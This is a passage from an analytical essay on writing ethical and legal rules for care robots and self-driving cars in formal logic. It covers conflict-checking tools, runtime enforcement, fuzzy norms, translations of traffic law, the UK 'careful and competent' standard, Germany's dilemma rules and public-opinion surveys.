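The shorter ban can also leave the robot unable to obey both rules. Suppose the alarm goes off first and the robot waits 90 seconds, as the fire rule allows. The user then falls and refuses help. The robot now has 30 seconds left to report the fire, but it may not make a call for 60 seconds. Whether this counts as a conflict depends on the definition. One tool described by Calinescu and colleagues looks for pairs of rules that no robot could always obey. These two do not qualify, because a robot that reports every fire immediately could obey both. *Analyzing and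 Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition, under which rules conflict if a robot that has broken none so far can reach a point where it must break one.

Their paper, which introduced LEGOS-SLEEC, covers four kinds of fault. Most of these examples come from a robot that helps people to dress:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
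| Conflict | After a request, the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes and must not open them for 40. |
| Redundancy | A rule to open the curtains within 30 minutes adds nothing if other rules already ensure it within 20. |
| Too restrictive | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of calling, so it cannot stay with the person for 30. |
| Insufficient | The robot must open the curtains on request "unless underDressed". This cancels the duty but does not forbid opening them. |

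Readers can easily misunderstand "unless" in the last example. Most would take the sentence to mean that the curtains stay closed while the user is undressed, but in the formal language the team has to add "then not OpenCurtain" to get that result. The robot also checks the condition only when the request is made. If the user is dressed then but undresses ten minutes later, the robot still has a duty to open the curtains.

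Once the rules are consistent, a model checker can compare them with the robot's design and give engineers examples of violations that they can act on immediately. In one example from Calinescu and colleagues, engineers had let the robot finish its current task before it dealt with an emergency. The checker produced a sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot takes five minutes to call for help, one more than the rule allows.

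### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

A correct design does not help if the software departs from it, so some researchers make the robot consult its rules as it runs. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates the rules into ordinary logic that standard solvers on a robot can process, though according to the paper an ethical review of the entire system remains essential. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues built a separate program that monitors the situation, works out which duties apply and passes them to the robot as tasks. The program can load new rules without changes to the robot's main software.

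Nine rules were written for a humanoid robot that coaches diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. In 750 tests with random conditions, the program applying the rules produced the duty they prescribed every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of this, and passing data between programs took most of the rest. A car at 50 km/h would travel about a metre in 76 milliseconds, so a similar program might be fast enough for many driving rules.

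These tests show that the program applies the rules correctly, because the researchers derived the expected answers from the same rules. They can't show that the rules are good. One rule applies when a patient in a training session is not exercising:

- The robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest,
- unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it encourages them,
- unless it has already encouraged them, in which case it asks on its screen what they would like to do,
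- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

In this system, an exception counts only if all the earlier ones also apply. A patient who finishes every repetition but hurts a knee on the last one therefore doesn't meet the first exception, and the robot shows them the next exercise. A patient who stops early in pain gets encouragement first. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and say that the robot's main program should handle severe problems. Calinescu and colleagues instead let the outermost true exception take effect, so under their interpretation the same written rule would make the robot alert the nurse in both cases.

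Four outside experts reviewed the nine rules and suggested changes, such as having the robot ask permission to leave the door open if the room gets too warm. All four work in computer science and had published on SLEEC rules. A nurse or a patient might have been more likely to ask about the knee.

De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated the training rule on a real robot. That prototype does not yet enforce time limits, which are important in rules about falls and fires.

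### Rules with degrees

Words such as "undressed" and "distressed" have no sharp boundary, but the rules described so far treat them as either true or false. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Their robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but if the user is also highly distressed, it opens them anyway.

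The user gives each type of clothing a score and sets a threshold for being dressed, such as 0.8. In one example, a dress scores 1, a nightgown 0.8, trousers 0.5, a shirt 0.4 and socks 0.1. Someone in a shirt and trousers totals 0.9 and counts as dressed, while someone in trousers and socks totals 0.6 and does not. For distress, the robot combines heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature with the user's age.

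The advantage is that the user can decide what "dressed" means, which varies a lot between people and cultures. The robot must still either open the curtains or leave them closed, so it still needs a sharp cutoff, now set by the threshold instead of the definition of the word. The distress score is harder to defend, because a fever or a brisk walk also changes these measurements, and a mistake could expose an undressed person to people in the street.

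The arithmetic also needs checking, because Assadi and Inverardi's formula adds the scores for different kinds of garment, while their step-by-step algorithm counts each distinct score only once. If a user gave shirts and trousers 0.4 each, someone wearing both would score 0.8 by the formula and count as dressed, but 0.4 by the algorithm and count as undressed. They illustrate the method with a case study of a healthcare robot. A useful next test would be to compare the robot's classifications with the judgments of the people whose curtains it opens.

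### Does formalisation improve the specification?

The best evidence that it does comes from Feng and colleagues, who tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems. These include the cooking and dressing robots, a drone that treats tree diseases, software that directs patients through a hospital emergency department, and a self-driving car that gives priority to emergency vehicles. The car alone has 19 rules with 20 exceptions.

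Eight people wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. Each system's team had one or two people with technical training and one to four without it. Each team discussed its rules, reviewed them by hand and agreed on them. The analysis found 62 problems in the 233 rules, or about one for every four rules.

That is a high rate for rules that a mixed group of experts had already approved, and it supports the claim that formal checks catch mistakes that careful readers miss. The tool also highlights the clauses responsible for each problem or gives a sequence of events that leads to it, so a lawyer can see what went wrong without reading a proof.

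The figure has limitations. The rule writers did not help design the tool, but they co-authored the paper and may have been more patient with formal notation than most lawyers or nurses would be. The total also counts a harmless duplicate the same as a conflict that stops a robot from reporting a fire, and it doesn't show how many of the problems would have come up in a second discussion in plain English.

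The tool can find a missing rule only if someone has written down the harm that the rule should prevent. The gap in the curtain rule was found only because "the robot exposes an undressed user" had already been listed as a concern. Calinescu and colleagues accept that it is hard to know when a set of rules is sufficient, and call for agreed criteria for when to stop.

The claim is well supported if "improve" means fewer contradictions and gaps in the written rules. It is much less certain that the resulting robots treat people better, because neither the count of faults nor the 750 tests measured that. To test this directly, two teams could write rules for the same robot in the same amount of time, with only one team using the tools. Patients and carers could then judge how the robot behaved under each set of rules, without knowing which team had written which.

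## The rules of the road and the careful driver

The care robot teams had to write most of their rules from scratch. Drivers already have a rule book in ordinary language, and it works fairly well. Britain's Highway Code can cover every public road in about 300 numbered rules because its readers fill in the rest. Drivers know that "take extra care" applies to fog, a loose dog or a ball rolling out between parked cars, although nobody listed them. A formal specification that listed hazards would miss any that its writers forgot.

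Exact numbers can also encourage bad driving, because some people drive right up to them. The Highway Code therefore warns that the speed limit is an absolute maximum and may be too fast for the conditions. Someone who drives at the limit in heavy rain can still be guilty of driving without due care. A court decides this by asking what a competent and careful driver would have done, so it can judge situations that Parliament did not foresee. The police also let many minor breaches go with a warning (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics of automated vehicles*), and few people would want a fine for every momentary lapse.

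All this depends on the reader already knowing what a hazard looks like. Software has to be given that knowledge, and several groups have tried to supply it by making the traffic rules exact.

### Junction rules in Logical English

In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) started with the Highway Code's fourteen rules on junctions (170 to 183). They used Logical English, a restricted form of English that lawyers can read and a computer can translate into Prolog, the language of the Deontic Machine, so that cars can query the rules. They want people and automated cars to follow one code, so that human drivers don't have to learn a second set of habits and investigators can examine the conduct of both on the same grounds.

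They do not report how many of the fourteen rules they finished. Their simulation has three roads and two junctions, one with traffic lights and one with stop signs. It shows that the parts work together but does not measure safety.

One of the printed rules is for "monitors", which are simulated cameras that record possible offences. Here it is in symbols, beside a paraphrase of the Highway Code:

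| Highway Code, paraphrased | Formal version |
|---|---|
| Do not move over the white line while the light is red. | RedLight(v) ∧ ¬Stopped(v) → PotentialViolation(v) |

The translation lost two things and added one:

- The formal version has no white line. A car braking gently towards a red light 40 metres away has not stopped, so it counts as a potential violator. Only the camera's narrow field of view prevents a false alarm.
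- A car that has overshot the line and come to rest in the middle of the junction does not count.
- The word "potential" is new. It separates what a camera can see from whether anyone deserves a penalty.

A second program, the validator, checks whether a vehicle that broke a rule had permission to do so. If it did, the violation is "mitigated"; otherwise, it is "punishable". Passing a red light is a mitigated violation for an ambulance but a punishable one for an ordinary car.

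But the validator accepts an excuse only if somebody has already written it down as a permission. Sartor and colleagues mention a driver who speeds because of a medical emergency. A court can accept that excuse even if no one has raised it before, but the validator can't. The ambulance's permission also doesn't cover a car that rolls over the line to let the ambulance through.

The easiest rules to translate were those that use MUST or MUST NOT, in capitals, to mark legal duties. Most of the others give advice, using phrases such as "should", "take extra care" or "look around". Sartor and colleagues accept that software may need extra common-sense rules to apply such phrases.

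Even a legal duty can come with a vague term. Under Rule 171, drivers must stop at the line at a stop sign and then wait for "a safe gap in the traffic". Suppose a car has to travel 12 metres to clear the junction and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. This takes

t = √(2 · 12 / 2) ≈ 3.5 seconds

With a margin of two seconds, the car needs a gap of 5.5 seconds, or 76 metres if the oncoming traffic is doing 50 km/h. If the approaching driver is doing 70 km/h, the margin shrinks to less than half a second. A longer margin would protect against speeding drivers but would hold up everyone waiting behind. The Highway Code leaves this choice to the driver, but a formal version has to specify the margin.

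### Dutch and German traffic law

In a 2017 case study of Dutch traffic law, Henry Prakken, a researcher in artificial intelligence and law, examined exceptions, conflicting rules, vague terms and the need for common-sense knowledge. He analysed the law but did not produce a working set of formal rules. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act illustrates the difficulty. It forbids any behaviour that causes *or could cause* danger on the road. Taken literally, it would forbid all driving, as Asimov's law would. Reed and colleagues cite Prakken in arguing that nobody can write an explicit rule for every situation.

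Work on German law has mostly started with motorways, where there are no pedestrians and few junctions. Manas and colleagues describe several projects that used temporal logic. In one, Esterle and colleagues formalised rules such as keeping a safe distance and passing only on the left. In another, a group led by Maierhofer formalised motorway rules from German law and the Vienna Convention, a UN treaty on road traffic, and later added right of way and traffic lights at urban junctions. Encoding an entire traffic code is so laborious that researchers often encode only some of its rules.

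The German rule on following distance shows what such a translation involves. Drivers must, "as a rule", stay far enough back to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. A simple formal version might be

□((behind ∧ ¬recent_cut_in) → gap ≥ d)

where d could come from an equation like Mobileye's. The phrase "as a rule" has become a single exception, for a vehicle that has just cut in. Someone must decide how long "recent" lasts. If it is one second, the car has to brake hard to restore the gap, which endangers whoever is behind. If it is ten, the car may tailgate for 200 metres at 72 km/h. German law also forbids the driver in front from braking hard without a "compelling reason". A child in the road is clearly one, but a pigeon may not be.

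Some versions of temporal logic measure how well a car complies with a rule. If the required gap is 40 metres, a gap of 45 scores +5 and a gap of 38 scores −2. Manas and colleagues think this helps with words such as "sufficient". An engineer can see from the score how close the car came to breaking the rule, but the 40-metre requirement still depends on somebody's assumptions about braking.

### Can anyone write judgement down?

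The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known explanation of why such words are hard to define. Suppose a by-law bans vehicles from a park. It clearly applies to a family car, but it is unclear whether it applies to a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that general words have "open texture", meaning a core of clear cases and borderline cases that somebody has to decide. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and often haven't decided what they want in cases they never considered.

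Hart thought this had benefits as well as drawbacks. A lawmaker who fixes the meaning of every word in advance decides unforeseen cases blindly. Standards such as "due care" let a court decide them later, when it knows the facts. But Hart's argument is no objection to formalising the core, where the answers are clear. For example, a car may not drive through a red light because its passenger is bored.

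John McDowell went further in his 1979 essay "Virtue and Reason", arguing that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. He thought good people see what matters in a situation without deriving it from a formula.

Jonathan Dancy adds that the same fact can be a reason for something in one case and a reason against it in another. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. For someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Similarly, slowing down near pedestrians is usually considerate, but in Wongpiromsarn's example slowing down made a pedestrian more likely to step into the road.

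Dancy's argument is a more serious problem for ranked rules than Hart's. Ross's duties can lose to weightier ones, but they always count in the same direction. Violation measures work the same way, so more clearance is never worse than less. If Dancy is right, such a measure will be wrong in some situations, and no change to the priority order will fix it.

Engineers can reply that defeasible rules allow for exceptions. This works for familiar exceptions, such as a police officer waving the car on. McDowell would answer that the list of exceptions never ends and that each one needs interpreting too, since the officer may be waving to a friend. That seems right about morality in general, but a car only needs rules that are good enough for the roads it drives on, plus a safe fallback for situations the rules don't cover.

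Another reply is to set explicit thresholds. A minimum gap of 5.5 seconds will sometimes be wrong, but people can test and debate it much more easily than the word "safe". The software needs a cut-off anyway, as with the fuzzy rules for opening curtains.

The most persuasive reply is that the car acts on some threshold whether or not anyone writes it down. At a stop sign, it either pulls out or waits. A tester could run a car with no written rule through simulated gaps of eight, seven and six seconds, and find where it stops pulling out. If a company leaves "safe gap" undefined, the decision falls to whoever trained the software rather than to a wise driver.

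McDowell could still be right despite this reply. The tester may find that the car's threshold varies with the rain, the size of the approaching vehicle and many other things, as a good driver's does. No short rule would then describe the car's behaviour, even though the behaviour would be definite.

Language models can use the informal text directly. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system by Cai and others that looks up the relevant traffic law and has a language model interpret it for the planner. Near a school bus with flashing lights, for example, it advises the car to stop. It distinguishes binding law from advice and explains its reasoning in plain language. Such a model might follow "take extra care" better than any formula could. But nobody can prove in advance how it will interpret a new case, so it makes sense to keep formal limits for the clear cases and use trained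 judgement within them. Hart's distinction between core and edge is a reasonable guide to where to use each.

### When good drivers break the rules

Clear prohibitions cause problems too, because careful drivers occasionally break them. Reed and colleagues looked at two examples, speeding and mounting the pavement. They informally asked experts for their views and used published responses to a consultation by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The consultation had 178 respondents.

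Some respondents would never let an automated car exceed the speed limit. They argued that any tolerance would become the new limit, and that a car should not begin a manoeuvre that might require speeding. Others would allow speeding for particular purposes, some for at most five or ten seconds. One purpose was to slow down smoothly where the limit drops, but a car with a good map can do that before it reaches the sign. Another was to finish overtaking when a vehicle is coming the other way, which is a better case for an exception because the car has already begun the manoeuvre.

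Views on mounting the pavement depended on the reason:

| Reason | Support among respondents |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a collision | A majority, as a last resort |
| Letting an emergency vehicle pass | A small majority, at low speed |
| Keeping traffic moving | About a third |

Many respondents also said that a car should never mount the pavement at speed. This is hard to reconcile with the first row. A car can creep up the kerb at walking pace to make room for an ambulance, but a car swerving to avoid a child is usually moving faster. A low speed cap would therefore allow the car to make room for the ambulance but usually forbid it from swerving onto the pavement to avoid the child, which is more urgent.

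British law does not settle exactly when drivers may leave the road. They have a defence if they did so to save a life, put out a fire or meet "any other like emergency", but the Law Commission found very little case law on what that phrase includes.

Automated cars also can't rely on the tolerance that human drivers enjoy. They record their speed and position, so every breach is on file.

Reed and colleagues propose that governments define an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores a car's possible actions and makes safety the main aim. The car would choose the action with the highest score, even if that meant breaking a traffic rule. An international body, such as the UN's road safety forum, would set the framework. National ministries would choose the values after public consultation, test them in simulation and revise them as evidence came in. Manufacturers could make their cars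 sporty or sedate within these limits. Owners could not alter the function, and Reed and colleagues reject an earlier proposal for an "ethical knob" that would let passengers choose how much the car should favour them over other people.

The proposal gives the moral decisions to people voters can remove, which is an advantage over leaving those decisions to manufacturers. But Reed and colleagues don't write such a function, and the Munich planner shows how much can depend on a single exponent. Their argument against explicit rules also counts against their proposal. If driving is too varied for anyone to list the right actions, it is unclear why a formula written in advance would score them correctly.

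Reed and colleagues also leave open whether the function should apply all the time or only in emergencies. If it applies all the time, every traffic rule becomes one consideration among many, and a car might run a red light whenever its calculation favoured doing so. Other drivers would find this hard to predict. They stress predictability, citing a study by Goodall in which other vehicles hit automated ones from behind 4.8 times as often as they hit human-driven ones. Goodall thought that where and when the automated vehicles stopped at junctions probably contributed. If the function applies only in emergencies, someone has to define an emergency. Ranked rules avoid some of this difficulty, because the car breaks a traffic rule only when every alternative breaks a more important one.

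### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies on an informal standard. The government can authorise a vehicle to drive itself in Great Britain only if the vehicle can do so "safely and legally", and a Statement of Safety Principles will guide that decision. The principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and that they make the roads safer overall.

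As of early December 2026, the statement is still a draft. The government published it on 17 June in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports a complaint from the Institute of the Motor Industry that the draft sets no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate these vehicles. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the final version before it takes effect.

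Under the draft's ten principles, self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. anticipate hazards and respond to them
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk
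8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within their design limits
10. suit the territory where they operate.

The principles contain no numbers and no order of priority. The first states no exception for justified rule-breaking, so a car that crosses a solid line to avoid a cyclist could satisfy the third principle and break the first. The minister must have "particular regard" to the principles and so could still accept such a manoeuvre, but an engineer can't know beforehand whether the minister will. The first principle also covers the Highway Code's advice, including the phrases Sartor and colleagues found difficult.

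Under the tenth principle, any data developers use from human drivers should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. A company that trained its planner on ordinary traffic, in which speeding is common, might have to filter its recordings.

Some people wanted a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government decided against it for several reasons:

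- Trials in Britain are too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term.
- Collision rates vary between types of road, and some police records are unreliable.
- Collision figures would arrive too late for the decision on whether to authorise a vehicle.

It also wants to match a planned UN regulation that uses the same "competent and careful" standard and could take effect in early 2027. The industry body ITS UK supports the draft, calling it a "strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

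The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, includes arguments for more precision. Some respondents objected that "careful and competent" means different things to different people, and that case law provides no absolute standard. Many thought clear definitions of acceptable risk would help insurers. Others suggested making automated vehicles ten times safer than human drivers, or requiring them to react faster than the 1.6 seconds that courts consider reasonable for a person.

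The reaction time shows why an exact figure can matter. At 50 km/h, a car travels 22 metres in 1.6 seconds but only 7 metres in half a second. A developer could use the extra 15 metres to make the car safer, or to let it follow more closely and still claim that the car is as safe as a careful human driver.

Other respondents wanted a standard above "careful and competent". The government replied that nobody had defined one. This objection is weak because, according to the consultation paper, no clear definition of "careful and competent" emerged either. In six public workshops, participants often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous but could easily describe the behaviour they expected. The researchers included Reed Mobility, Nick Reed's company, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

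The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a way to make the standard more specific without using a formula. For automated lane-keeping systems, it defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. In Britain, the agency that runs driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' assessment for automated vehicles. Either approach would give an assessor something definite to apply, though the result would still depend heavily on the assessor's judgement.

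The government's arguments are persuasive against collision targets at the point of authorisation, but they don't apply to numerical limits on behaviour, such as a minimum gap at a junction or a maximum reaction time, which testers can check in simulation before a car drives on public roads. Collision figures would suit the annual report on the whole fleet that the Act requires. Waymo's American data show that comparisons with human drivers become possible once a fleet is large enough. Over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. But that benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with careful and competent drivers.

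## Germany's ethics code and public judgement

Germany wrote its ethical principles before its law, whereas Britain passed its law first and is still drafting the principles. In September 2016 a 14-member commission chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, began work on ethical guidelines for automated driving. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the president of the motoring club ADAC and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules the following June, and a 2021 law took up several of them.

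The German case is a good test of whether exact rules help the public decide. The argument that they do assumes people can understand a rule well enough to reject it. The commission wanted the public to see how companies program their cars, and it wanted an independent body to review the guidance.

### Rules for unavoidable accidents

The commission wanted cars to drive so defensively that dilemmas do not arise in the first place. For accidents that remain unavoidable, it set these rules:

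- Protecting human life comes before protecting animals or property.
- The car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may weigh one victim's life against another's, which the commission calls "offsetting".
- Designing the software so that fewer people are hurt overall "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not.

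The commission knew that its rule of putting people before property could sometimes cause more harm. Hitting a tanker might cause an oil spill, and hitting the wrong building might cut off a city's electricity, which could hurt far more people than the crash. The commission adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would give the right answer in most cases.

The ban on using personal features is the easiest to formalise. If two scenes differ only in someone's age or gender, the planner must choose the same trajectory in both, and a tester can check this with pairs of simulations. But children are also smaller than adults, and Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that sensors have more trouble detecting small objects. A car may therefore treat children differently without having any data on age. Whoever writes the test has to decide whether to keep body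 size constant.

The ban on offsetting victims seems to contradict the permission to reduce injuries. The commission starts its explanation from a 2006 ruling by Germany's constitutional court that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. It argued that programming a car is different because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. Like vaccination, such programming could be in everyone's interest beforehand, including those it later harms, if it lowers the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

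The commission thought it might be reasonable to save as many people as possible when several are already in immediate danger, but its members could not agree and asked for further research. They did not conclude that a car may kill one person to save several.

### Three formal readings of one sentence

How should a planner "reduce the number of personal injuries"? Let pᵢ(a) be the probability that trajectory a injures person i, and let b be braking in a straight line. Here are three possible readings:

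- **Fewest injuries:** choose the trajectory with the lowest Σ pᵢ(a).
- **No new victims:** do the same, but exclude any trajectory that endangers someone whom braking would not. Anyone with pᵢ(b) = 0 must also have pᵢ(a) = 0.
- **Nobody worse off:** do the same, but exclude any trajectory that raises anyone's risk. Everyone must have pᵢ(a) ≤ pᵢ(b).

Suppose three pedestrians step into the road too close for the car to stop. A cyclist is riding beside the car, and another person is standing on the pavement. The car brakes in all four options, and its passengers are safe. With invented probabilities of injury, the choice looks like this:

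| Trajectory | Each pedestrian in the road | Cyclist | Person on the pavement | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | 40% | 10% | 0 | 1.3 |
| Steer slightly within the lane | 35% | 10% | 0 | 1.15 |
| Swerve towards the cyclist | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0.8 |
| Swerve onto the pavement | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0.6 |

The car steers onto the pavement under "fewest injuries" and towards the cyclist under "no new victims", while "nobody worse off" allows only the slight steering. All three choices lead to fewer expected injuries than braking in a straight line.

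The rule about uninvolved people probably forbids swerving onto the pavement. The cyclist is a harder case, because the cyclist is already in some danger and swerving would make that danger five times greater to benefit three other people. This is close to the question the commission could not agree on. The formal readings don't resolve it, but they show exactly which point the members would have had to vote on.

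They also show an ambiguity in the vaccination argument. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people has a 26% risk if the car brakes in a straight line and a 12% risk if it swerves onto the pavement. Everybody in that position gains from "fewest injuries", which suggests that the commission should have accepted it.

But people do not all have the same chance of being in each position. Take someone who is on the pavement in a share q of such emergencies and is otherwise one of the pedestrians in the road. The swerve lowers that person's risk only if

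0.6q < 0.4(1 − q)

which means that q must be below 0.4. A small child who walks along pavements but may not cross roads alone would be above that figure and would lose from the policy. Taken literally, "in equal measure" is even stricter, since hardly any program could lower everyone's risk by the same amount.

### From the code into law

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account and put human life first. If every option endangers human life, it must not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

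These provisions contain no rule on the number of victims or on uninvolved people. The rules "fewest injuries", "no new victims" and "nobody worse off" all seem to satisfy their wording, although the constitution may exclude some of them. The federal government argued in the memorandum to its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), that any attempt to regulate individual dilemmas in advance would leave gaps, so a general rule was more suitable.

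That is a fair argument against listing scenarios, but a less convincing one for leaving out the numbers question, which a general rule could settle. Under the bill, the manufacturer must formally declare to the vehicle authority that its car meets the requirements, so in practice the manufacturer decides how to interpret them.

The bill is more definite about a much more common problem, where a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass an obstacle. The car must put itself into a "minimal-risk" state and suggest a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. Ranked rules would let the car cross the line by itself. The German solution keeps a person responsible for the exception but delays everyone behind the car.

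The main Europe-wide counterpart to the German code is *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by 14 experts for the European Commission. Its 20 recommendations cover road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. On dilemmas, they focus on distributing risk fairly among road users rather than on choosing victims. The Munich planner puts this idea into a formula. The recommendations are advice to policymakers, manufacturers and researchers, and have no legal force.

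Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *AI4People*, went a little further than the German commission, on which Christoph Lütge had served. They agreed that cars should be allowed to balance risks or estimated harm responsibly "at any time". They wanted legislators to consult the groups affected and then decide which fundamental rights take priority when they conflict.

### What people say they want

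If legislators are to settle the question, they may want to know what the public thinks. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans, each with between 182 and 451 participants. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian.

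Participants were reluctant, however, to buy a car that would sacrifice them and a family member to save more people. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying one was 19, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. They also did not want the government to impose the sacrifice. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the regulation could cause more deaths than it prevented by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

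The participants were not a representative sample, and they answered in 2015, when almost none of them could have ridden in a driverless car. People taking a short robotaxi ride may also judge such a rule differently from people buying a family car. Still, the fact that people can approve of a rule without accepting it for themselves is a good reason not to treat one survey question as a public mandate. The German commission took a position between these two attitudes, holding that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their life for others.

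The far larger Moral Machine experiment showed visitors to its website pairs of outcomes for a car with failed brakes and collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) lists the nine preferences the experiment found. The strongest were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and the law-abiding over lawbreakers. Participants also tended to spare people of high social status, people of healthy weight and women.

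Several of these preferences would be illegal to program into a German car. The preferences also varied by region. The preference for the young was much weaker in Eastern countries than elsewhere, and the preference for saving more lives was strongest in Western countries.

The experiment made people choose which side to spare. A smaller study by Bigman and Gray, with fewer than 1,000 participants, added the option of treating both sides equally. With that option, the share who favoured people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% wanted the car to treat all ages equally. However, 53.1% wanted it to spare those who had obeyed the traffic rules.

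The same study's findings on whether people prefer to save the larger group are disputed. In a 2025 book, the philosopher Norbert Paulo and the lawyer Lando Kirchmair, who had earlier criticised the Munich planner, wrote that 81.6% still preferred to save more lives and only 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and concluded that the two figures appear to be reversed. If so, the book loses one of the main supports for what it calls perhaps its most important finding, that most people want to protect the larger group.

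It would still be unclear what the 81.6% wanted. "Treat people equally" could mean counting each person as one, which leads to "fewest injuries", but it could also mean never raising anyone's risk, or tossing a coin. A survey that showed participants the four trajectories and asked them to pick one would be easier to interpret.

Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, did something similar in virtual reality. They put 189 people at the wheel of a simulated car that had to hit somebody in one of two lanes. These were the main results:

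| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| One adult or two | 7 of 189 hit the two |
| One adult or four | 12 of 189 hit the four |
| One adult or six | 7 of 189 hit the six |
| Younger or older person | Most spared the younger |
| One adult on the pavement or a larger group in the road | Most drove onto the pavement |
| Own life or a group in the road | About half always sacrificed themselves, even for one person |

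Most drivers therefore acted to minimise the number of injuries, even when this meant hitting someone on the pavement, whom the German code would probably protect. This tendency was clearest when three or more people were in the road.

Faulhaber and colleagues suggest that their results could guide the programming of real cars. But the drivers knew that nobody would die, and some said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone. In the self-sacrifice scenes, one participant drove into the group to stop the car before it went over a cliff, expecting to cause injuries but no deaths. The outcomes were also certain, since one lane or the other was always occupied, whereas a real planner has to work with probabilities.

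### Who has the authority to decide?

Paulo and Kirchmair argue that, "like it or not", the public has to decide whom cars save. They start with a method by Savulescu and colleagues rather than programming the winner of a poll. The method filters out preferences that come from prejudice or the framing of survey questions, then identifies policies that fit both the remaining preferences and established moral theories. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker.

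Age is an example of how the method works. The Moral Machine participants favoured the young, but most of Bigman and Gray's participants did not. Moral theories also disagree, since utilitarians might save the person with more years to live, while Kantians would forbid the comparison. The method then applies the right to equal treatment, so the car ignores age, as German law requires.

Savulescu and colleagues give two good reasons for including public opinion. First, philosophers have no agreed theory that engineers could install, and their intuitions can also be swayed by the wording of a case. Second, in a democracy, public support for a policy counts in its favour. Savulescu and colleagues reject letting each owner program their own car, because most would protect themselves and leave everyone worse off.

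Hölzer agrees that public opinion should play a part but finds the method vague. It does not specify how much weight to give preferences and theories, and human rights may rule out some policies without choosing among the rest. In the cyclist example, "no new victims" and "nobody worse off" might both pass every stage.

Hölzer also thinks the scenarios require more than the technology can do. Current cars cannot reliably detect age, gender or status, and they cannot always count the people in front of them. Paulo and Kirchmair say regulation "needs to talk to code", but their book includes no engineer's view of what code can do. Hölzer proposes that cars brake by default and not swerve, because leaving the lane adds risks the car can't predict.

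A UN regulation on automated lane-keeping is already close to this. As Hölzer describes it, the car may swerve only under three conditions:

1. The manoeuvre is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users.
2. It does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
3. It does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

In the example, these conditions would probably permit the slight steering and forbid both swerves, as "nobody worse off" does. But "at least as safe for other road users" could mean at least as safe for each of them or for all of them combined.

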